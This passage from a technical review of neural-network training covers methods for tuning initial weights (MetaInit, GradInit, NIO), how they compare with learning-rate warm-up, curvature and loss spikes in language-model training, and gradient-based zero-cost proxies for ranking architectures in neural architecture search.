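At 12 blocks, similar gradient growth did not guarantee similar training speed. In the later blocks, gradients grew about as much in the pre-LN network as in an erf network with α = 0.9. Yet the erf network learned more slowly than the pre-LN network at α = 0.8, about as fast at α = 0.6, and faster at α = 0.4. Changing the initial gain of the layer normalisation closed part of the gap. Within the erf family, the Jacobian norm helped identify which networks would become unstable, but it did not correctly predict their learning speed relative to pre-LN networks.

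## Tuning initial weights by gradient criteria, and the comparison with learning-rate warm-up

The Jacobian norm can show that initial weights are badly scaled, but formulas for the right scale exist only for architectures that someone has analysed. Three methods search for the scale automatically. Each draws random weights, multiplies every weight matrix by its own positive factor, and adjusts these factors by gradient descent to improve a score of the rescaled weights. Ordinary training then begins from those weights. The alternative is learning-rate warm-up, which leaves the initial weights unchanged and raises the learning rate from a very small value over the first few hundred or thousand steps.

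### MetaInit: how fast the gradient changes

Dauphin and Schoenholz (2019), in *MetaInit*, start from the idea that gradient descent works best where curvature barely affects the gradient. Their score, the gradient quotient, is the average relative change of the gradient's entries after one step with a learning rate of 1:

GQ = (1/N) Σ_i |g_i(θ − g)/(g_i(θ) + ε_i) − 1|

Here N is the number of parameters, g_i(θ) is the i-th entry of the gradient at the starting weights, and g_i(θ − g) is the same entry after the step. The small number ε_i has the same sign as g_i(θ) and prevents division by zero.

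Suppose a network has two parameters and its gradient is (1, 1). If the step changes the gradient to (2, 1), the first entry has changed by 100% and the second hasn't changed, so GQ is 0.5. If the gradient becomes (1, −1), GQ is 1, and if the gradient stays the same, GQ is 0.

The gradient quotient can distinguish starting points that the gradient norm cannot. For the two-parameter loss used earlier, the gradient has length 1.4 both at distance 1 along the steep diagonal and at distance 7 along the flat one. The quotients at these points are 1.4 and 0.2, which are the curvatures in the two directions. A vanishing gradient does not get a good score, because if g_i is zero before and after the step, its term in the quotient is |0/ε_i − 1| = 1.

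However, a single near-zero denominator can dominate an average of ratios. When the two displacements are combined, the second entry of the gradient is zero, and with the default ε of 0.00001 the quotient is about 59,000. MetaInit uses only the sign of the quotient's derivative when it adjusts each weight norm, to keep such entries from disrupting the search.

The search runs on random noise with random labels, so it needs no real data. It takes 500 steps by default. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, it took 11 minutes on eight GPUs, a little under 1% of the training time. In 28-layer linear networks that started with weights far too small or too large, the search found weight norms close to those given by the Glorot rule. In linear residual networks, it found norms close to those given by Fixup, a rule that shrinks the residual branches as the number of blocks grows.

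Dauphin and Schoenholz then trained image networks without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. The table gives test errors and, for comparison, results with batch normalisation and with LSUV, which rescales each layer until its outputs have variance 1.

| Network | GQ, untuned | Error, untuned | GQ, MetaInit | Error, MetaInit | Error, LSUV | Error, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 28 layers | 1.00 | 90.0% | 0.54 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
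| Residual, 28 layers | 0.87 | 3.2% | 0.45 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Residual, 202 layers | 2.72 | 6.7% | 0.53 | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

The untuned plain network did no better than guessing because its signal vanished. Its weights were orthogonal, and its activation function initially halved every value. Halving a signal 28 times leaves about four billionths of it, and the backpropagated error shrinks in the same way. The network's gradient quotient was 1.00, the value that a vanishing gradient gives. Doubling the weights would have restored the scale, and LSUV, which uses only the size of the forward signal, also reached 3.7% error. The improvement from 90.0% to 3.7% therefore shows that MetaInit can correct a wrong scale without information about its cause, but not that the quotient detects anything that the layer factor χ would not.

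The residual networks are a better test. Halving helps there because it weakens the branches, but a fixed factor is not enough at 202 layers. LSUV, which does not shrink the branches with depth, did worse than no tuning, whereas MetaInit cut the error from 6.7% to 3.8%. The quotient does not predict which architectures train better, though, since the network with a quotient of 2.72 trained fairly well and the one with 1.00 did not train.

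On ImageNet, the benefit again depended on whether the untuned scale suited the network. With ReLU, ResNet-50 had an error of 24.6% after MetaInit and 24.3% without it. With Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU, MetaInit reduced the error from 99.9% to 24.0%. The search needed batches of 4,096 examples and some tuning of its own settings, and Dauphin and Schoenholz warn that it can fail for very large models.

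### GradInit: the loss after one step

The gradient quotient takes no account of the optimiser or learning rate that will be used in training. Zhu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *GradInit*, chose a more direct score, the loss after the first training step. Their method solves

minimise C₂(θ − ηu) subject to |g| ≤ γ

where g is the gradient on one batch, u is the update that the optimiser computes from it, η is the planned learning rate, and C₂ is the loss on a second batch. Half of the second batch consists of examples from the first.

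The cap γ on the gradient norm prevents a search over weight scales from improving its score simply by enlarging the gradient, without finding a better direction. To first order, a gradient descent step lowers the loss by η|g|², so the cap limits the predicted decrease to ηγ². Zhu and colleagues recommend setting ηγ² to 0.1, which gives γ = 1 at a learning rate of 0.1. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the predicted decrease from the first step is at most about 4%.

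The value of 0.1 for ηγ² is a rule of thumb. On ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives a loss three times as large, Zhu and colleagues used γ = 3, which raises ηγ² to 0.9. For Adam, whose first step moves every weight by the same amount, they capped the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries instead.

When the search was run without the cap on VGG-19, a plain 19-layer image network, with batch normalisation, and used the same batch for both the gradient and the loss, the initial gradient norm rose to 190.6. One step could sometimes cut the loss on that batch by more than half, but test accuracy after a full pass through the data was 10.3%, about the same as guessing. The linear estimate is meaningless for such a large gradient, since at a learning rate of 0.1 it predicts a decrease of about 3,600. When half of the examples used for the loss were new, the gradient norm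 stayed at 8.6 even without the cap, and accuracy after one pass was 38.4%. Enlarging the gradient of one batch does little to reduce the loss on other examples, so including new examples also helps limit the gradient norm.

Zhu and colleagues compared GradInit with He's rule, MetaInit and an extra pass of warm-up before training. They trained all networks at a learning rate of 0.1. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 test accuracy after the first pass and the best accuracy overall.

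| Initialisation | VGG-19, batch norm | ResNet-110, no batch norm | ResNet-110, batch norm | ResNet-1202, batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He's rule | 12.6% / 94.4% | 16.1% / 94.2% | 23.2% / 95.0% | 12.9% / 94.4% |
| Extra warm-up pass | 53.5% / 94.7% | 19.8% / 94.1% | 48.7% / 95.1% | 28.1% / 95.4% |
| MetaInit | 35.1% / 94.6% | 14.6% / 94.2% | 29.0% / 94.8% | 11.7% / 95.0% |
| GradInit | 47.8% / 95.1% | 36.2% / 94.6% | 38.2% / 95.4% | 29.0% / 96.2% |

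GradInit gave the best final accuracy in all four networks, but it beat warm-up by at most 0.8 percentage points. Warm-up gave a faster start in two of the networks. The first-pass accuracies are weak evidence of training speed at a tuned learning rate, because all the networks shared one rate.

In VGG-19 with batch normalisation, GradInit's search reduced the variance of the gradient between batches by four orders of magnitude, but it reduced the imbalance between layers much less. The ratio of the gradient's standard deviation in the first convolutional layer to that in the sixteenth fell only from 205 to 165. Much of the change came from shrinking the last few layers and enlarging the weights that feed into normalisation steps. Normalisation cancels the scale of those weights, so enlarging them only makes each update smaller relative to the weights. To that extent, GradInit has the same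 effect as a smaller learning rate for those layers.

GradInit can also replace warm-up. The original transformer applies layer normalisation after each residual addition (post-LN) and usually does not converge without warm-up. Zhu and colleagues used GradInit to train it without warm-up on German–English translation. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 36.1 with Adam and 35.6 with stochastic gradient descent. The ordinary initialisation with warm-up had scored 35.6 in earlier work. The GradInit search took 780 iterations, while warm-up usually takes 4,000 steps. When they shortened warm-up to 780 steps, the model did not converge at learning rates of 0.0003 or more.

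### NIO: agreement between examples

Both scores so far treat a batch as a whole, although the gradients of its examples may point in different directions. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, studied this conflict. They say that a set of examples has gradient confusion of at most c if

g_a · g_b ≥ −c for every pair of examples a and b

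They proved that stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate converges exponentially fast to an error floor proportional to c, under standard smoothness conditions and a condition that rules out poor local minima. Their bounds for Gaussian initialisation indicate that confusion increases with depth and decreases with width. In linear networks with orthogonal weights, confusion does not depend on depth, which fits the depth-independent training times that Saxe and colleagues measured.

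*Towards Theoretically Inspired Neural Initialization Optimization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced NIO, a method that tunes initial weights to increase agreement between the gradients of different examples. It maximises GradCosine, the average cosine between those gradients, together with the average gradient norm. Like GradInit, it caps the largest norm. To save memory, it splits a batch into a few overlapping parts and compares their gradients instead of those of single examples.

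Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that a search that minimises the variance between gradients could do so by shrinking them all to zero. GradInit has the opposite shortcut, because its search can enlarge the gradient. The cosine between gradients does not depend on their length, so neither shrinking nor enlarging them improves it.

High agreement is not always desirable, though, because it may be a sign that the Jacobian has lost directions. Within one layer, the cosine between two examples' weight gradients is the cosine between their activations times the cosine between their backpropagated errors. Suppose that a network gives ten classes equal probability and has the same activations and the same isometric Jacobian for every input. Two examples' gradients then have a cosine of 1 if they share a class and −1/9 if they do not, so the average is zero when the classes are balanced. If the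 Jacobian instead keeps only one direction, all the backpropagated errors lie on a single line. The average can then be as high as 0.64, when the errors of nine classes point one way and those of the tenth point the other way. Gradient confusion is a less demanding criterion, because it is already zero when all the gradients are perpendicular.

Yang, Wang and colleagues proved that a related quantity bounds both the training loss and the error on new data, assuming that the loss of each example is nearly convex around the starting point. That quantity depends on the best weights for each example separately. NIO estimates those weights from a single gradient step, so the guarantee does not directly apply to the quantity NIO optimises.

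The improvements were small but consistent. For ResNet-110 with batch normalisation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.53% under He's rule to 96.13%, compared with 95.81% for GradInit and 95.56% for warm-up. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet it rose from 76.43% to 76.71%. The differences were larger for the Swin Transformer, an image model that normally needs warm-up:

| Initialisation | ImageNet accuracy without warm-up | With warm-up |
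|---|---|---|
| He's rule | did not converge | 79.4% |
| Truncated normal | did not converge | 81.3% |
| GradInit | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| NIO | 80.9% | 81.3% |

NIO made the model trainable without warm-up, but the usual truncated normal weights with warm-up did slightly better. With warm-up, NIO did not improve on the truncated normal weights.

### Warm-up from the same weights

The results for Swin suggest that tuned weights and warm-up solve the same problem. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, tested this by measuring sharpness at initialisation and during training. The stability threshold of 2/η holds for a loss with fixed curvature, so it might not have applied to real networks, whose curvature changes. Across image classifiers and transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, training succeeded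 only when the sharpness settled near or below 2/η. Runs that diverged were above this threshold shortly before they did so.

Their clearest comparison used a WideResNet (a residual network with wide layers) without batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20.

- From the default weights, the network diverged within 3 steps.
- From the same weights, with a learning rate that rose to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, it trained. Its sharpness fell as the learning rate rose.
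- From weights tuned by MetaInit, it trained without warm-up. Its sharpness started far below the threshold, rose to about 20 and then fluctuated around that value.

Warm-up works because training can recover when the sharpness slightly exceeds the threshold of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Steps along the steepest direction overshoot by more and more until the weights reach a flatter region, where training is stable again. If the learning rate is so high that the sharpness is far above the threshold, the weights diverge before they reach such a region. As warm-up raises the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the threshold falls from 200 to 20, and each small excess pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. Gilmer and colleagues found that the sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warm-up phase, in both short and long warm-ups.

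Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, has a similar effect because it makes the steps smaller where curvature is high. The table compares both remedies with tuned or specially designed initialisations.

| Network and data | Changed initial weights | Warm-up or clipping |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, no batch norm, CIFAR-10 | MetaInit: 97.1% | warm-up: 97.2% |
| ResNet-50, no batch norm, ImageNet | MetaInit and Fixup: 76.0% | warm-up: 76.2% |
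| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | GradInit: 94.85% | clipping: 94.65% |

The comparison in the last row depends on how the baseline clips gradients. Zhu and colleagues had clipped them to norm 1 and reported 93.97% for their baseline. Gradient norms during training were typically about 5, so clipping had in effect cut the learning rate to a fifth. Raising the limit to 6 closed most of the gap to GradInit.

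The figures for the changed initialisations come from the original papers, not from runs under identical conditions. Gilmer and colleagues also list 76.2% for GradInit on ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, but Zhu and colleagues report 76.2% with batch normalisation and 75.8% without. Warm-up matches the tuned weights whichever figure is used. Besides these test accuracies, Gilmer and colleagues compared the final training loss of the WideResNets over a range of learning rates, and found that warm-up, MetaInit and normalisation each made higher rates usable. The case for tuned weights is strongest in extremely deep networks. On ResNet-1202, GradInit was 0.8 points ahead of warm-up, though Zhu and colleagues fixed the warm-up at one pass through the training data.

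The effect of tuned weights on sharpness did not last. A DenseNet-100 initialised with GradInit began training with sharpness well below the threshold, but within a few steps its sharpness was almost the same as that of a network trained with warm-up and clipping. After 3,000 steps, even the gradient quotient that MetaInit minimises depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that initialisation might have a lasting influence on smaller Hessian eigenvalues, which they did not track.

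### Wrong predictions at step zero

The two WideResNet runs from the default weights had the same gradient norm, Jacobian spectrum and sharpness at step zero, yet one diverged and the other trained. Measurements of the initial weights alone therefore cannot predict whether a run will succeed, because the result also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The network is trainable with a tuned schedule, and its high initial sharpness only requires small first steps.

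Initial sharpness can also rank two architectures wrongly. DenseNets with batch normalisation started out sharper than those without it, and some diverged at lower learning rates. With warm-up, however, the normalised networks trained at rates above 0.1, where the others diverged with or without warm-up.

Low sharpness at initialisation does not guarantee stable training either. Some transformers, and a WideResNet tuned by MetaInit, began with sharpness below 2/η and still diverged. Their sharpness rose quickly over the first steps and crossed that threshold before the loss diverged at around step 90. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that an analysis of gradients or curvature at initialisation should also cover how they change during training.

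Extreme initial gradient norms are more informative about trainability. A six-layer transformer without layer normalisation had an initial gradient norm of about 10^20 and did not train with warm-up alone. Dividing its initial weights by four made it trainable with warm-up and clipping, and it reached a BLEU score of 27.10, compared with 27.01 for a transformer with layer normalisation.

High curvature can also slow training without making it fail. Gilmer and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of the WideResNet by 1.5 and searched for the best learning rate at batch sizes from 16 to 4,096. The best rate stayed at about 0.003, which was almost always the largest at which training did not diverge, and larger batches barely reduced the number of steps needed to reach 85% validation accuracy. With batch normalisation and ordinary weights, both the best rate and the training speed grew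 almost in proportion to the batch size. When the best learning rate is the largest at which training does not diverge, curvature probably limits the speed of training.

### Other reasons for warm-up

Recent theories explain why curvature is high at the start of training without assuming a flaw in the initial weights. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (2025) assumes that curvature is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. This gap is large in an untrained network, so the safe step size is small at first and grows as the loss falls. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) uses a similar condition to derive a schedule that sets the learning rate from the current loss. This schedule matched tuned linear warm-up on language and vision tasks.

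Warm-up may also help when there is no danger of divergence. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) analyses a loss with one steep direction, which holds all the initial error, and one nearly flat direction. Each step removes error from the steep direction, but the noise from random batches moves some of it into the flat direction, where it takes much longer to remove. With a learning rate η, curvature h in the steep direction and a large batch, the amount moved for each unit of error removed is proportional to

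ηh/(2 − ηh)

A step with ηh = 1, where η is the learning rate and h the curvature, adds 19 times as much variance from batch noise per unit of loss removed as a step with ηh = 0.1. Warm-up therefore gives a higher loss at first and a lower one later than training without it. If there were no batch noise, the loss with warm-up would be higher throughout. Initial sharpness alone cannot predict the benefit of warm-up, which also depends on the batch size and the length of training.

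The length of warm-up also matters in practice. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tested whether the best learning rate for narrow models also suits wide ones under μP, a set of rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width. When warm-up was only 1% to 5% of training, instabilities made the loss curves too noisy to tell. At 10%, the results were much more consistent across widths.

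### Curvature in language-model training

Measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue takes many extra passes and is impractical for large language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, instead look for the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next update would increase the loss. They define critical sharpness as 2/η_c. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until it brackets η_c and then narrows the interval, which usually takes five or six forward passes.

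For gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, critical sharpness is the curvature along the gradient, the κ in the one-step formula. It can be much lower than the sharpness if the gradient points mostly in flat directions. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss did not increase until the learning rate reached up to 20 times the usual threshold of 2 divided by the sharpness. This helps explain why some networks train from a start that looks unstable.

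They also address a gap left by Gilmer and colleagues, who could not say what the threshold should be for Adam. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, so the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian after the same rescaling. The threshold for its largest eigenvalue is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ is the momentum setting. At the common value β₁ = 0.9, the second factor is 19. In GPT-style transformers trained with Adam, warm-up pushed the rescaled sharpness down. It then stayed near the threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed.

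Kalra and colleagues also measured critical sharpness at public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Sharpness dropped rapidly early in training, then rose for the rest of the four-trillion-token pre-training run. The learning rate fell after the first 2,000 steps, which raised the stability threshold, so the growing sharpness need not mean that training was becoming unstable. It does show that the curvature at initialisation was not representative of curvature later in training.

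### Jacobians that become unstable later

Gradients can also explode long after a stable start. Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, traced such explosions to the singular values of the weight matrices. They measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 4 for singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for (2, 0, 0, 0), although the mean squared singular value is 1 for both. A large square Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width. If the stable rank falls to a quarter of its initial value while the sum of squares stays the same, the largest singular value doubles.

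In a five-million-parameter language model with 24 layers, the stable rank of the early layers fell sharply around step 20,000. At the same time, the layer Jacobians became more aligned, meaning that the direction one layer stretched most was increasingly the one the next layer stretched most. The gradients then exploded, and the run failed around step 30,000.

Ren and colleagues explain the explosion with a lower bound. If each layer's Jacobian has a largest singular value of at least M, and the alignment between neighbouring layers (the cosine between those two directions) is at least a, they state that the largest singular value of the whole product is at least

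(aM)^L / a

With M = 2, a = 0.9 and 24 layers, the bound is about 1.5 million. It does not always hold, because the other singular directions can cancel part of the product. For example, if the matrix A sits between a matrix that keeps only the first axis and one that keeps only the second, both stretching by 1.4, then M = 1.4 and a = 0.71. The bound is then 1.37, but the largest singular value of the product is only 1.18. The cancellation matters less when each layer's largest singular value is far above the rest, so the proposed mechanism is still a plausible explanation of the explosion.

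An intervention provides better evidence. Every 100 steps, the MSign method sets all the non-zero singular values of a weight matrix to the same value, which restores the stable rank without changing the mean squared singular value. Ren and colleagues tested it on four models with between five million and three billion parameters. All four failed with the ordinary optimiser, at about steps 2,000, 3,000, 30,000 and 50,000, but trained with MSign. In the two smallest models, applying MSign only to the attention weights prevented failure, but applying it only to the MLP weights did not. Ren and colleagues tried only one learning rate per model, so a lower rate might also have prevented the failures. They present the mechanism as one sufficient cause, possibly among others.

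Smaller initial weights do not always prevent failures late in training. In *MIST*, a family of chemistry models described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the training loss sometimes jumped suddenly and did not recover without intervention. This happened only in models with at least ten layers and became more likely with depth. Drawing the initial weights with a lower variance did not help.

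*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes the immediate trigger of a jump in the loss from an underlying instability that makes the model susceptible. This distinction fits an episode in the training of K2-Horizon, a family of open language models with up to 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18 near step 199,555. An automatic monitor repeatedly restarted the run from a checkpoint at step 199,500, but in five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, the loss jumped again within the next few steps. A restart from step 196,000 passed the same point without a jump.

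These jumps continued late into training, and in the first of the largest model's two training phases, only 49% of them began in the first 40% of the schedule. Even the current gradient norm was of little use for predicting them in advance. In that phase, each standard deviation of elevation in the log norm during the previous ten steps multiplied the odds of a jump by 1.9. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect, and the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the jump.

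## Ranking untrained architectures by gradient norm

The tuning methods keep a network's architecture fixed and look for better initial weights. Neural architecture search instead compares many architectures to find the one that will be most accurate after training. Training every candidate takes a lot of compute, and early searches used thousands of GPU-days. A zero-cost proxy replaces this training with a score computed on the untrained network from about one batch of data. The search then trains only the candidates with the highest scores.

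Researchers test such scores on benchmarks in which every candidate network has already been trained. NAS-Bench-201, the most common one, contains small convolutional networks for images. Each network repeats a block with six connections, and each connection is one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. The benchmark provides the accuracies of all 5⁶ = 15,625 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes.

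The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation between score and accuracy. It is 1 if the two put the networks in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. If a score ranks four networks 1, 2, 3, 4 and their ranks by accuracy are 2, 1, 4, 3, the correlation is 0.6.

### The first results for grad_norm

Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, proposed the gradient norm as a score. Their version, grad_norm, adds up the norms of the individual layers' gradients on one batch:

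grad_norm = |∇_1 C| + |∇_2 C| + ⋯ + |∇_L C|

where ∇_l C is the gradient for the weights of layer l. For two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, grad_norm is 7, whereas the full gradient has length 5. Higher scores are supposed to mean better networks.

The table gives the rank correlations that Abdelfattah and colleagues found, along with those of three other scores explained below.

| Benchmark | grad_norm | SNIP | GraSP | jacov |
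|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet, 120 classes | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| NAS-Bench-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Recurrent language models | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition | 0.06 | −0.01 | – | −0.38 |

On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, grad_norm ranked networks almost as well as an established shortcut, which trains a shrunken version of each network for 20 passes through the data and had a correlation of 0.61. A better choice of shrunken network raised the shortcut's correlation to about 0.8. But grad_norm ranked networks poorly on NAS-Bench-101, which has 423,000 image networks, and was useless for speech. For language models, larger gradients went with slightly worse results. Abdelfattah and colleagues did not try to explain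 why any of the scores works or fails.

### SNIP and GraSP come from pruning

Pruning removes weights from a network so that it needs fewer resources to run. It usually happens during or after training, but some methods choose the weights to remove before training starts. *NEAR* (2024) notes that SNIP and GraSP come from this work on pruning, but grad_norm does not.

SNIP estimates how much the loss changes when a weight is removed. Removing the weight θ_i sets it to zero, a change of −θ_i, so to first order the loss changes by −g_i θ_i, where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ_i. The weight's score is the size of this change, |g_i θ_i|.

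GraSP estimates how removing each weight would change the gradient norm. The derivative of |g|² with respect to the weights is 2Hg, where H is the Hessian, so removing θ_i changes |g|² by about −2θ_i (Hg)_i. The GraSP score is half of this, −θ_i (Hg)_i. The gradient norm would grow if a weight with a high score were removed, and GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores.

To score a whole network, Abdelfattah and colleagues added up the scores of all its weights. The sums for grad_norm, SNIP and GraSP are closely related. If every weight matrix feeds into a normalisation step, multiplying all the weights by c divides the gradient by c, so Hθ = −g and the summed GraSP score is exactly |g|². *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) reviews a more general proof that, under smoothness conditions on the loss, all three match the trace norm of the neural tangent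 kernel up to constant factors. This trace norm is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, so it does not measure how uneven they are.

Unlike the gradient norm, SNIP has the advantage of not changing when one ReLU layer's weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten. Each weight's gradient changes by the inverse factor, so each product g_i θ_i stays the same. Yet SNIP and grad_norm had nearly identical correlations on NAS-Bench-201, so dependence on weight scale is probably not the main weakness of grad_norm there. This makes sense if all candidates draw their weights by the same rule.

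Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, checked how much SNIP and GraSP reveal about individual weights. They pruned four standard image networks, trained what was left, and compared the result with two altered versions:

- In the first, they kept the number of weights removed from each layer but chose at random which ones to remove.
- In the second, they kept the choice of weights but drew new random values for those that remained.

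Neither change reduced accuracy, and in some cases accuracy improved. The scores at initialisation therefore provide a good fraction to prune in each layer, but the choice of weights within a layer could as well be random. The same two changes do reduce accuracy for a method that removes the smallest weights after training. This method also performed better overall. On VGG-16, a plain 16-layer network, it could remove 93.1% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 59% for SNIP before training and 20% for random pruning.

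When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP after some training, it became more accurate and also sensitive to shuffling. So the formula can identify important weights, but the gradients of an untrained network contain little information about them. A score for a whole network could still be useful, since it needs no information about single weights. The result suggests that the useful part of the signal concerns layers and their sizes.

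### Jacobians of different inputs

The score called jacov (also jacob_cov) uses input-output Jacobians, but it does not measure isometry. It takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input in a batch, which gives one vector per input, and computes the correlations between these vectors. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) describes the score as a divergence between two normal distributions, one with this correlation matrix and one with no correlations. Up to constants, this gives

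jacov = −Σ_i (ln λ_i + 1/λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, with a small number added to avoid division by zero. For two inputs with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. The score is −2 for r = 0 and about −8.9 for r = 0.9. The idea is that a network whose Jacobians differ between inputs can tell those inputs apart.

A deep linear network with orthogonal weights has perfect isometry, but its Jacobian is the same for every input, so all the correlations are 1 and it gets the worst possible jacov score. Dividing every Jacobian by a million leaves the correlations unchanged, so a network can also have a perfect jacov score and vanishing gradients. Isometry describes how a network scales different directions around a single input, while jacov measures how the Jacobian varies between inputs.

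In wide tanh networks, the similarity between inputs predicted trainability better than the gradient norm did, which is consistent with jacov beating grad_norm on NAS-Bench-201. But jacov's correlation was −0.38 on the speech benchmark, and it failed on a set of well-known hand-designed image models. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest that jacov works better among networks of similar structure than among unrelated ones.

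### Larger tests, with parameter count as a baseline

A simple alternative to all these scores is to prefer the network with the most parameters. Krishnakumar and colleagues compared 13 scores, including parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), on 28 combinations of search space and task. They computed 1.5 million scores, averaging 2.6 seconds each on ordinary processors.

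Nearly all the scores worked on NAS-Bench-201, but few worked elsewhere. On average, SNIP and GraSP did worse than both simple counts on the other benchmarks. The two best scores overall were FLOPs and nwot, which measures whether different inputs activate different ReLU units. In an extra test on 100 architectures from FBNet, a search space that had produced competitive practical networks, the correlation was 0.65 for FLOPs, 0.51 for SNIP, 0.43 for grad_norm and −0.26 for GraSP.

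A search needs the best network, and a decent overall correlation does not guarantee a good first choice. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, therefore also reported the test accuracy of the networks that each score chose. Their results for NAS-Bench-201 and for a second space, in which the structure is fixed and only the layer widths vary, were as follows:

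| Chosen by | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | NAS-Bench-201, ImageNet, 120 classes | Widths only, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grad_norm | 60.02% | 29.27% | 48.44% |
| SNIP | 60.02% | 29.27% | 68.36% |
| GraSP | 60.02% | 5.46% | 57.40% |
| jacov | 68.89% | 25.07% | 55.04% |
| Parameter count | 71.11% | 41.44% | 70.28% |
| Best available | 73.51% | 47.31% | 70.92% |

Selecting by grad_norm on CIFAR-100 gave a network 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the best, while selecting by parameter count gave one 2.4 points less accurate. Li, Hoang and colleagues also computed correlations among only the most accurate 5% of networks, where almost every score, including parameter count, did much worse.

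Some scores did beat parameter count. Among MobileNet-v2 networks, a family designed for phones, grad_norm was one of several that did slightly better. In a search for full-size ImageNet networks, selecting networks by the condition number of the neural tangent kernel led to an accuracy of 73.63%, compared with 72.87% for parameter count and 71.46% for grad_norm. This result fits the theory that uneven eigenvalues slow training, but it comes from a single search space.

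The scores also contain more information together than separately. Krishnakumar and colleagues used 100 fully trained networks to fit a statistical model that predicts accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100. Its rank correlation on other networks rose from 0.64 with only a description of each architecture as input to 0.91 with the 13 scores added. However, this approach gives up the main attraction of the scores because it requires training 100 networks first.

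### Why the norm ranks architectures badly

The grad_norm score partly measures network size. In a wide ReLU network under He's rule, the squared length of the activations grows in proportion to the width n, while the length of the backpropagated error does not depend on n. Each hidden layer's squared gradient norm is the product of the two squared lengths, so it also grows in proportion to n. (The average that Hanin and Nica calculated does not depend on width because they instead put a factor of √(2/n) in front of each weight matrix.) Doubling all the widths therefore makes grad_norm about 41% larger without making the gradients any healthier, and doubling the number of layers doubles grad_norm.

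The same reasoning shows that SNIP depends more strongly on width. A layer has n² weights, and the typical size of g_i θ_i is proportional to 1/n, so the sum grows in proportion to n. This may be why SNIP chose a much better network than grad_norm in the space where only widths vary.

Size predicts accuracy in these benchmarks, but grad_norm is a noisy measure of size. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that the correlation between grad_norm and parameter count across architectures was 0.30 on NAS-Bench-101 and 0.51 on NAS-Bench-301, another set of image networks. On NAS-Bench-201, the number of active operations in the block had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy but −0.04 with grad_norm.

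They also tried to correct scores for such biases by dividing each score by the biased quantity plus a constant. For SynFlow, a pruning score that needs no data, this raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. For the plain norm of the weights, removing the preference for convolutions over pooling cut the correlation from 0.42 to 0.10, so most of the original correlation had come from that preference.

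A second problem is that grad_norm has no upper limit, although very large gradients are a bad sign, which is why methods that tune initial weights cap the gradient norm. The convolutions in NAS-Bench-201 all use batch normalisation, which makes gradients explode with depth unless skip connections prevent it. A block without skip connections can therefore get a high score because its gradients are unstable. The number of skip connections had a correlation of −0.26 with grad_norm and −0.06 with accuracy. However, skip connections also replace operations that have weights, so this could be another effect of size. Exploding gradients in some candidates would also explain how grad_norm can have a correlation of about 0.6 with accuracy over the whole benchmark and still choose a poor network, because a search uses only the highest scores.

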